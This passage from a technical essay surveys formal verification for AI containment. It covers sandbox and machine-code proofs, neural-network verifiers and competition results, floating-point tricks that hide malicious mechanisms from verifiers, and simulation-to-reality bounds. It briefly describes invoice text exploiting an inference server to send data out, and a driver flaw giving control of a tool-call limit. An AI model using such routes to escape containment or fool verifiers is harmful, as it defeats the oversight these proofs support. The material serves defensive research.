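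This work could eventually help with `run_python`, the weakest part of the bookkeeper's enclosure. A designer could give the agent a restricted Python that can open files and network connections only through the approved tools. The theorem would then have to show that the interpreter enforces this restriction. Proving that the interpreter matches standard Python would not help, since standard Python lets programs open files and connections directly.

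### The processors and libraries that people use

Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, not RISC-V, and with glibc, which loads when a program starts. Their proofs use musl, a simpler C library that the compiler builds into the program.

Leip shows how much difference this makes. C programs often use `strcmp` to compare two pieces of text. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, 4 of which are jumps. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because glibc's programmers optimised it for speed. Zellic had to reason about this version even for a very simple program, since glibc calls `strcmp` while starting up.

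Zellic's first published proof covers a process from start to exit, including the start-up code, memory allocation, input and output. The program may still crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing. Zellic began the project in mid-September 2026 and published this result on 30 October, so proofs for common processors may soon catch up with those for processors that are easier to verify.

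However, the theorem applies only if the processor matches the one in the developers' own test machine, nothing outside the process interferes with it, and the kernel never refuses a request for memory. A sandbox can easily break the last assumption. If the testers cap the bookkeeper's memory, the kernel enforces the cap by refusing requests, and the theorem no longer covers the run. Someone would have to extend the proof to cover refusals before a designer could use it with a memory cap.

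### From a security protocol to its instructions

The DeepMind result proves much more about what the software achieves. The Signal protocol encrypts messages in several popular apps. Cryptographers had long studied such protocols on paper, but a coding error can make an implementation of a sound protocol insecure. Chaudhuri and colleagues present the first proofs that connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

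The properties include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still can't read old messages, and post-compromise security, which means the conversation can become secret again after a theft. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the theorem covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages. It doesn't cover the whole library, or the app and phone around it.

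An AI agent drafted the specifications with guidance from people, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. They produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which nobody needs to read because Lean checks them. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the result on the same day with a lower count, "over three million".

People do have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the AArch64 processor. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need more than six weeks to read them, and a careful reviewer would probably be slower. Other projects can use the same processor model, so much of this work would not have to be repeated. But an error in the model's description of one common instruction could undermine every proof that relies on that description.

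These results don't yet combine into a verified computer. To join two layers, someone has to prove that the lower one provides what the upper one assumes. seL4 doesn't behave like the Linux that Anthropic and Theorem model, so the proofs about their libraries don't apply on top of seL4. The three machine-code projects also use three different processor models. For an ordinary sandbox, someone would have to prove that Linux, or at least the part the sandbox uses, behaves as Anthropic and Theorem model it.

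### Checking fragments of sandbox code

Looking for only one type of error takes much less work. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) proposes checking the C and C++ code of AI sandboxes for arithmetic errors before anyone runs a powerful model inside them. Its tool, COBALT, scans source code for risky operations such as multiplications and type conversions. It turns each one into a formula in which the inputs can have any value of their type. The solver Z3 then searches for values that cause an overflow.

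Blain reports problems in four well-known programs, although none of them is an AI sandbox. Mosquitto, which passes messages between devices, subtracts two lengths from a 16-bit counter without checking that the result is positive. With a counter of 1 and lengths of 3 and 5, the result should be −7, but it wraps around to 65,529, and the program reads far past the end of the data. The maintainers acknowledged the report. In wolfSSL, an encryption library, a developer confirmed an error the day Blain reported it, and the project merged a fix.

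This makes COBALT useful for finding bugs, but its formulas represent simplified fragments of programs. They can leave out checks elsewhere in the code, the compiler's effects and the way functions call each other. Z3 may therefore find a dangerous input that an earlier check in the real program already rejects. If Z3 finds none, the proof applies only to the fragment, under the assumptions Blain wrote in. For example, Z3 confirms that $16 \times n$ can't overflow when $n$ is small enough, but not that the real program enforces the limit.

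One of the printed certificates is also vacuous. To confirm the wolfSSL fix, Blain uses Z3 to check whether a 32-bit number can be greater than $2^{32}-1$. No 32-bit number can, so Z3 would return the same result whatever the code did, and that result isn't evidence for the fix. The fix is still sound, because the C language defines the operation for unsigned numbers.

### The machines that run AI models

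None of these proofs covers the machines that run the AI system itself. The neural network runs on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do many operations at once. A driver in the operating system's kernel controls the accelerators. Above the driver, a program called an inference server collects requests and returns the model's output.

Current proof methods are a poor match for inference servers and accelerator code. Inference servers use many threads and load libraries while they run, and the formal models behind the Anthropic–Theorem and Zellic proofs exclude both. A machine-level proof of the accelerator's own code needs an exact description of every instruction, but NVIDIA publishes only brief descriptions of the instructions its GPUs actually execute. ARIA's cybersecurity call is an attempt to close part of this gap.

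How much the gap matters depends on the theorem. Moon and Varshney's proof covers every possible request, including those from a GPU that makes arithmetic errors or an inference server that an attacker controls, so it doesn't require anyone to verify that the GPU calculates correctly.

It does matter what else the accelerator and its software can reach. If the GPU is in the same computer as the containment layer, a flaw in the GPU's driver could give an attacker control of the kernel and of `calls_left`. Designers can avoid this by putting the two on separate computers, connected by a link that carries only text. The software on the containment computer must still handle any text safely, which is the kind of property the no-crash proofs establish.

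The inference computer must then have no other connection. If text in an invoice exploits a bug in the inference server, and the server can reach the internet, the attacker can send data out without a tool call, and effect exclusivity fails. A dedicated computer with a single link would be expensive and inconvenient for large laboratories, which run many experiments on shared clusters where each server needs connections for storage, monitoring and other users' requests. However, it would replace millions of lines of unverified driver and server code in the trusted base with a much smaller claim about one link.

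Separation helps less with a training run, where the calculation on the accelerators is itself the experiment. A limit on running time is still feasible, because a small independent controller can cut the power after a set number of hours, whatever the software on the accelerators does. Limiting what the network learns in that time would need a proof about the network.

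## Proving bounds on the neural network itself

A neural network with fixed weights is a mathematical function $f$ that turns one list of numbers into another. To verify it, one chooses a set of inputs $D$ and a set of permitted outputs $P$, and tries to prove that

$$f(x) \in P \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

For an image classifier, $D$ might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given photo's by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. $P$ might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" highest. The classifier is locally robust around that photo if every image in $D$ produces an output in $P$. A verifier returns "proved", "false" or "don't know", and usually includes a counterexample with "false". It is complete if it proves every true property, given enough time.

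A proof of this kind covers only the current weights, so it can't limit what the network learns from further training.

### Two neurons, worked by hand

Most of the networks that researchers verify alternate between weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

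Suppose we want to prove that $y \le 1.5$. Interval arithmetic tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity could have. Both differences are between −1 and 1, so each ReLU is between 0 and 1, and $y$ is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that $y \le 1.5$. The intervals don't record that each difference is the negative of the other, so they don't rule out both differences being 1, which is what $y = 2$ would require.

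Splitting the problem into two cases proves that $y$ is never more than 1. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU is 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2 \le 1$. If $x_1 < x_2$, the first ReLU is 0 and $y = x_2 - x_1 \le 1$.

Interval arithmetic is a form of relaxation, which replaces the exact set of possible values with a larger but simpler set. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when the replacement set is much too large. These mistakes are safe because they can leave a true property unproved but can't prove a false one.

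A better relaxation makes the split unnecessary here. For $t$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(t)$ is never above the straight line $(t+1)/2$. Therefore

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} \;=\; 1.$$

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, preserve how each term depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$. Linear bound propagation applies this idea layer by layer, but its bounds aren't always exact. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the true maximum is 1, but the lines give an upper bound of $x_1 + \tfrac12$, which can be as high as 1.5.

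Branch-and-bound combines relaxation with splitting. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too weak, the verifier splits the problem in two, for example according to whether the input to one neuron is negative, and computes a new bound for each part. It continues until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. It doesn't need to split on a neuron whose input has the same sign throughout $D$, but $k$ neurons whose input sign is undecided can produce $2^k$ parts. For 300 such neurons, that's about $2 \times 10^{90}$ parts.

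### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this kind of verification is NP-complete, according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025). No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and one that did would also solve thousands of other hard problems.

Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why verification is difficult. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 when this condition is violated and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per condition, the neurons sum to 0 exactly when every condition is satisfied. Other neurons can exclude fractional inputs, since between 0 and 1, $x - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is 0 only at the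 two ends. Proving that the sum is never 0 for true-or-false inputs therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly.

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One of the properties they checked is, roughly, that the network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

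Verifiers have become much faster since then. In the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Four tools settled all 100 logic puzzles, which were encoded as networks and had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier.

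### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound. It also won in 2025, against six other tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows its 2026 results on some of the benchmarks.

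| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision advisories are appropriate | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel don't change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
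| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network was easier to verify than transformers with about a two-thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The size of the input set also matters, and some of the VGGNet-16 questions vary only a single pixel. The way a network is written can also affect difficulty. One benchmark rewrites networks into equivalent ones with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

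The designers chose the questions, so the 94% doesn't estimate the chance of success on a new network. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify. Another benchmark deliberately included questions that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to answer within 1,000 seconds, and the tool settled 38 of the benchmark's 60 questions.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. In one example from the competition, a network trained this way correctly classified 57% of a set of small photos. A verifier could prove for only 35% of the set that the network would still be correct if each pixel changed by up to 8/255.

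AI systems can now write competitive verifiers. Vibecheck, which took two months to build with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108 questions and came second. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, 1,135 in total. Agate accounted for 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor performance to a bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one such error. But the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

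A low error count also doesn't make a tool sound. SobolBox had only two wrong answers, but it reports "proved" when it has searched for a violation and found none, a method its developer calls unsound. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a separately checkable proof for each "proved" result. For now, a tester who relies on one of these tools must include the whole verifier in the trusted base.

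### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer. Suppose that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel, and that a noisy copy of the photo gets the label "stop sign" with probability $p > \tfrac12$. Then "stop sign" remains the most common answer for every image within the distance

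$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no larger radius is valid without more information about the network.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the photo, and changing the photo moves the cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the images labelled "stop sign" from the rest. If a fraction $p$ of the cloud is on the "stop sign" side, the cloud's centre is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the boundary, and the majority label changes only once the centre has crossed it.

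Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by sampling. If the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign", then $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about 1.23. The procedure can therefore issue a false certificate, with a probability of at most one in 1,000.

The method works for networks of any size, but it certifies the majority vote, not the original network. To benefit from the certificate, a system has to take the vote every time it makes a decision. With 1,000 copies per decision, a 1,000-step agent run would need a million network evaluations. For text, the normal noise has to be replaced with something like random word deletion, which leads to different formulas.

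### Bounds on what a language model writes

Given a text, a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The response to a given prompt therefore has an exact probability of breaking a rule, such as "never reveal a supplier's bank details".

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on this probability by searching a tree of possible beginnings of the response. According to Moon and Varshney, the method applies to rules that, once broken, stay broken however the response continues. A rule against revealing the bank details is one example. Suppose the search has found complete responses that obey the rule, with a total probability of 0.62, and beginnings that already break it, with a total of 0.03. The other 0.35 belongs to unfinished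 responses that could still obey or break the rule. The probability of obeying the rule is then between 0.62 and 0.97. Exploring more of the tree narrows this range, and the bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five language models on three safety tasks. They certified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a sampling-based verifier did, with fewer runs of the model. Certifying that a prompt is safe is harder. You can prove that the risk is at least 1% by finding violations with a total probability of 1%, but to prove that it is at most 1%, the search has to account for 99% of all the probability. Even if the most likely token has a 90% chance at every step, the most likely response of 100 tokens has a probability of only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, so the search might have to cover an enormous number of responses.

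Each of these bounds also covers only one prompt, and every new invoice changes the bookkeeper's prompt. Other methods cover many prompts but rely on statistics. Moon and Varshney describe two of them, both from 2026. C³LLM computes confidence intervals for the risk in conversations of several turns. Lumos provides a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts, and runs statistical tests on it. If 3 of 1,000 independently sampled conversations went wrong, a 95% confidence interval of the kind C³LLM uses would put the failure rate between about 0.06% and 0.87%.

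These methods require only running the model, so they can be used on frontier models. But the interval applies only to the distribution the testers chose, whereas Dalrymple wanted a bound that holds for every starting condition.

Very rare behaviour is especially hard to measure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for estimating it with a guarantee of accuracy, which the paper notes earlier techniques lacked.

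Another option is to verify a small filter that screens text for a larger system. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. One version recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier must determine whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases and found a misclassified point in 61% of the boxes. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so an unusual rewording could end up outside the box.

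### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Gross and colleagues (2024) used such findings in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to shorten proofs about one-layer transformers that output the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove a transformer's accuracy is to run it on every input, which takes about 16.8 million runs for four numbers from 0 to 63.

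Suppose a researcher discovers that the transformer gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can check that the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs gets enough extra weight and that copying works for each of the 64 numbers. It then has to subtract an allowance for everything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound with less computation, so the proof also measures how good the explanation is.

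The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are random, their sum is typically about 0.06, but a worst-case proof has to allow for a sum of 1. Larger networks have many more such terms, and the total allowance can soon exceed the effect the proof is about. Gross and colleagues suggest using typical-case estimates instead, but these would not be guarantees. The bounds they prove are on average accuracy, so they don't rule out a failure on any particular input.

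*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates to BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters, and to models about the size of GPT-2. The certificates are meant to show that a finding about one part of the network holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, not just for the sentence a researcher studied. The choice of neighbourhood affected the results for two components of BERT-tiny's first layer, which were indistinguishable when the neighbourhood was a small ball around each input but distinguishable when it was fitted to actual paraphrases.

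The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 124 million parameters. GPT-3, released a year later, has 175 billion, and the leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models. Frontier models are therefore probably at least 1,000 times larger than the networks these certificates cover. Some simpler checks work on larger models. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that one fast type of robustness check has reached models with billions of parameters.

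### Why robustness isn't good conduct

Even a robustness proof for a frontier model wouldn't show that the model behaves well. Robustness means that similar inputs get the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. A bookkeeping agent that pays every invoice, including forged ones, is perfectly robust. If an agent pays a forged invoice, a robustness proof for that input guarantees that it will also pay slightly altered copies.

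The inputs defined as "similar" can also be nearly identical. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this doesn't cover what happens when the robot turns around. In text, a small change can reverse the meaning. "Pay this invoice" and "Don't pay this invoice" differ by one word, and an agent that responded to both in the same way would count as robust but would fail to follow at least one of the instructions.

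Some proofs about networks do concern how a system acts, such as those for ACAS Xu. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, tools check whether a controller meets safety conditions in every state within given limits, not just near some tested states. Three tools resolved all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These proofs are possible because each state consists of only two to six numbers with a physical meaning, so people can write down which states are dangerous. Such proofs are therefore realistic for an experiment with a small controller in a simple simulator, but not for the bookkeeper, which reads free text.

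### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that calculates with real numbers. Actual computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of nearly every operation. In the 32-bit format, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

The result depends on the order of operations. It also depends on the precision, since both sums are 1 in the 64-bit format. Rounding can make even simple facts about a function false. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks. With real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as its input increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

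Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding errors can defeat a proof of robustness. They exploited these errors to find images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had proved it would not. Szász and colleagues point out that the attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different precision.

Their own attacks also work when the precision is the same. They added a neuron that calculates a sum such as

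$$\underbrace{1 + \dots + 1}_{512} + \,\omega - \omega,$$

where $\omega$ is $2^{24}$ in the 32-bit format. Added from left to right, this gives 512. If $\omega$ comes first, each added 1 disappears in the rounding, and the result is 0. An attacker can connect such a neuron to a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers, so that the network behaves normally on one computer and maliciously on another.

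Szász and colleagues hid several such mechanisms in a network that recognises handwritten digits. On a GPU, one version classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, because the software added the numbers in a different order. The researchers tested ten verifier configurations, including ones based on an earlier version of α,β-CROWN. All ten caught the version that reacted to batch size but missed the mechanism that reacts to precision and the one based on the sum above. The sum-based mechanism never activated in the eight computing environments the researchers tried.

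This is a serious problem if an attacker may have chosen the weights, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a mechanism by accident. Murray's results support this distinction. Murray studied a formally verified program that certifies robustness in exact arithmetic. It relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. Let $m$ be the margin by which the winning class beats another class. The program certifies that the winner still beats that class for all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ if

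$$m > L\varepsilon.$$

For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for distances below about two millionths, which are too small to matter. At the usual distances, a search found none for the test images. Murray then added a huge constant to one layer of each network and subtracted its effect in the next. With real numbers, the two changes almost exactly cancel and the certifier's calculation stays the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. At least 24 of one network's 9,549 certificates were then false, as were 7.9% of another's, although the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

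The repair is to require a larger margin. In simplified form, the new condition is

$$m > L\varepsilon + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is a proven limit on how much rounding can affect the margin, both for the original input and for every input within distance $\varepsilon$. Murray's certifier rejects every certificate that the search had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input, and on most of the networks it certifies nearly as many inputs as before. Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The theory covers only simple networks whose activation functions involve no rounding, which excludes transformers. It also assumes standard rounding rules.

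The competition's organisers also have to deal with rounding. Since 2026, a counterexample has fully counted only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when they run the network in a fixed software environment. If it misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof, so two contradictory answers to the same question can both earn points.

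Szász and colleagues suggest making the computation deterministic and having the verifier use the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the running network. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which makes rounding error easier to bound. According to *TAO* (2025), systems that make GPU calculations exactly reproducible exist, but they are slower and take engineering work. An inference server normally groups requests from different users to save time, so the batch size can depend on how busy the server is, and the order of additions can change with it. To rely on a proof about the network, a tester would have to fix the batch size, the software and the type of GPU for the whole experiment.

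## Certifying a simulation and applying the result to the real world

A proof about a neural network covers one decision at a time, but in an experiment each decision changes what the network sees next. For example, when an AI bookkeeper pays an invoice, the balance in the simulated bank falls, which changes the next statement it reads. To show that a whole run is safe, a prover has to analyse the network together with its environment, which is usually simulated.

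Someone who calls such an experiment certified could mean any of these claims:

- *The simulator's code is correct.* For example, no sequence of orders takes the simulated account below zero.
- *The AI system stays safe inside the simulator.* For example, the agent never pays a forged invoice during the simulated day.
- *The simulator resembles reality closely enough.* For example, real banks and suppliers behave so much like the simulated ones that the results carry over.

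The code's correctness is the easiest part to prove. Suppose a simulated bank carries out an agent's order only if the amount is no more than the account balance. An account that starts with money in it never goes below zero, whatever the agent orders. But a real bank might charge a monthly fee, which can overdraw an account without any order. The proof is still correct for the simulator, but it doesn't apply to the real bank because the simulator has no fees.

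### Following a controller step by step

Reachability analysis can prove that an AI system stays safe inside a modelled environment. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It then repeats this for each further step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run from the starting set can become unsafe within the steps checked.

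Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this to a car that has to stop before it hits an obstacle. The state consists of the distance $d$ in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another chooses a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1. The next state is

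$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u).$$

Suppose the car is 20 to 21 metres away, its speed is between 10 and 10.1 metres per second, and the verifier has proved that $u$ will be between 0.4 and 0.6. One step later, the distance is between 19.495 and 20.5 metres, and the speed is between about 9.71 and 9.87 metres per second. The range of possible speeds has grown by half in a twentieth of a second. A run has 238 steps, so the computed sets can grow until they include crashes that could never happen.

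Akinwande and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the starting states into 10,000 small cells. They also worked backwards from the crash to compute a set containing every state from which the car could still hit the obstacle. If the forward set at some step doesn't overlap this backward set, the car is safe from then on.

The verifier also needs a mathematical description of the images the camera might produce, and no formula exists for them. The researchers replaced the camera with a generative network that turns a state and a few extra numbers into an image. The proof covers every image this network can produce.

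For a grayscale version of the problem, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe run from each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The backward analysis completed 3,774 of the proofs. The whole calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that the earlier method couldn't decide.

This is a complete answer about the modelled car, but the model is two steps removed from the real car. The generative network imitates images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and CARLA imitates the world. The network's imitation is also rough, scoring 0.449 on a common measure of image similarity where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues built another network that scored 0.713, but their complete result is for the one that scored 0.449. They acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee connecting the generated images to a real camera's.

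More accurate perception can also make verification harder. In a comparison of distance-estimation networks on a colour version of the problem, about 10 GPU-hours were enough to verify 120 cells with a simple network but only 10 cells with a larger one, which had less than half the error.

The car's state is just two numbers, whereas the bookkeeper's includes all the text it has read. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that even for controllers like the car's, current tools can't yet handle the network sizes and complicated dynamics of many real applications.

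### Proofs with no time limit

The braking result covers about 12 seconds. A barrier certificate can cover a run of any length. It is a function $b$ of the state that meets three conditions:

- $b(x) \ge 0$ for every starting state $x$.
- $b(x) < 0$ for every unsafe state $x$.
- If $b(x) \ge 0$, then $b(x') \ge 0$ for every state $x'$ that can come next.

By induction, $b$ never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. In the simulated bank, the account balance is a barrier certificate against overdrafts. For more complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as $b$. Training doesn't guarantee that the network meets the conditions, so it has to be checked. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes methods for doing this.

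Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, used a similar argument for a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Let $c$ be the current concentration, $f(c)$ the dose the network chooses, and $h(D)$ the most that a dose $D$ adds to the concentration at its peak. The network has to satisfy

$$c + h(f(c)) \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

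for every $c$ up to the limit $C_{\text{safe}}$. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 12, the next dose may add at most 8. By the time of the following dose, the earlier doses have all passed their peaks, so the concentration is falling. If it is then 9, the new dose may add up to 11. The total never exceeds 20, however many doses follow.

An automatic verifier called Marabou checks the inequality for the network, and a proof in Rocq shows that the inequality is sufficient. Using both tools is useful because Marabou can't verify properties over unlimited time, and a manual Rocq proof about thousands of neurons would be impractical. However, the Rocq proof takes Marabou's result as an axiom, so Marabou is part of the trusted base.

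The theorem is about a simplified model that treats the body as a single well-mixed container, and the proof assumes that the network knows the exact drug concentration. The guarantee is also one-sided, because a controller that gave only a trace of the drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate how well their network treats patients.

The theorem as printed also leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, since it adds up only the concentrations from the controller's own doses. The same argument should cover this initial drug, because its concentration only declines, but the formula would need a term for it.

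### Three million clean runs

Nobody can yet do this kind of analysis for an agent that reads free text. Testers can instead run the agent in the simulator many times and count the failures. The calculation that gave 30,000 clean runs for a bound of one in 10,000 works for any failure rate $p$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$, the testers need $n$ independent runs without a failure, where

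$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million runs without a failure. If each run of the bookkeeping test takes a day, the runs would take about 8,200 years on one machine, or one year on 8,200 machines. If one run fails, the testers need about 4.7 million runs in total for the same bound.

The testers also have to decide in advance what counts as an attempt. Suppose developers modify the agent after each failure and start counting again. A version with a failure rate of exactly one in a million runs has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developers try ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

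This method doesn't require knowing how the agent works, and it can be used even when a proof may be impossible to find. But the result covers only situations that occur as often in the simulator as they will in reality. If the simulated suppliers never send a forged invoice, three million runs provide no evidence about how the agent handles forgeries.

### From simulated risk to real risk

To transfer a probability from the simulator to reality, one needs a bound on how much the two differ. Let a history be everything that the agent sees and does during a run. The total variation distance between simulated and real histories is the largest difference in probability for any event:

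$$\delta = \max_A \left|\,P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\,\right|.$$

Harm is one such event, so

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P_{\text{sim}}(\text{harm}) + \delta.$$

Small errors at each step add up, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for an imperfect world model. If the simulated and real distributions of what happens next differ by at most $\eta$ after any history, then $\delta$ over $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\eta)^n$, which is no more than $n\eta$.

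With an error of 0.00001 per step, the total error over a run of 1,000 steps can add up to $\delta = 0.01$. If the testers have shown that the simulated risk is at most one in a million, they can conclude only that the real risk is at most 0.010001. With 3,000 runs instead of three million, they could have bounded the simulated risk at 0.001 and the real risk at 0.011, which is almost as good.

For runs of 1,000 steps, keeping $\delta$ to one in a million would require an error per step of at most one in a billion. Even if testers could recognise every mismatch, confirming this would take about three billion real steps without a mismatch. That is three million real runs, as many as they would need to measure the real risk directly. So for very small risks, testing a simulator against reality doesn't reduce the amount of real-world testing needed, unless the testers know something else about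 how the two are related.

If the simulator allows every history that can really happen, a proof that no history in the simulator is harmful also applies to reality, without any $\delta$. This is the advantage of a model in which an invoice may contain any text. The advantage applies only to absolute limits. Random testing will probably never produce a forged invoice that appears once in a trillion simulated runs, even though the simulator allows it.

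Engineers can also measure the gap and design a controller that tolerates it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) compares a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator. It computes a limit $\gamma(x,u)$ on how much their predictions can differ when the robot is in state $x$ and takes action $u$. The controller has to be safe for every difference within that limit.

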